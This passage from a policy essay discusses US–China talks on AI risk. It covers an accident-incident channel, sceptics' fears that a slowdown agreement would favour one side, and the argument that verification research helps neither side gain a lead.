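Others think the two countries can only reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings, and the current talks fit this view. An incident channel needs little verification because neither country has to give anything up and both would benefit from avoiding a war over a malfunctioning AI agent. But it wouldn't slow AI down, and if Amodei is right about the next year, the countries will need to do more than warn each other about accidents.

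Sceptics object that talks help whichever side is behind. Americans who hold this view fear that China would use a slowdown to catch up while hiding some of its own work, and that Chinese inspectors would learn from what they saw in American data centres. Some Chinese critics fear the opposite, that an agreement would keep China in second place.

Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different agreements. If Washington relaxed chip controls in return for promises it couldn't check, China would gain. If both countries stopped training larger models while the controls stayed in place, America would probably keep its lead. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against an agreement that lacks verification or has badly chosen terms, and weaker against research on verification. That research gives neither side a lead, and it would take years to finish even if both governments decided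 tomorrow to seek a slowdown.
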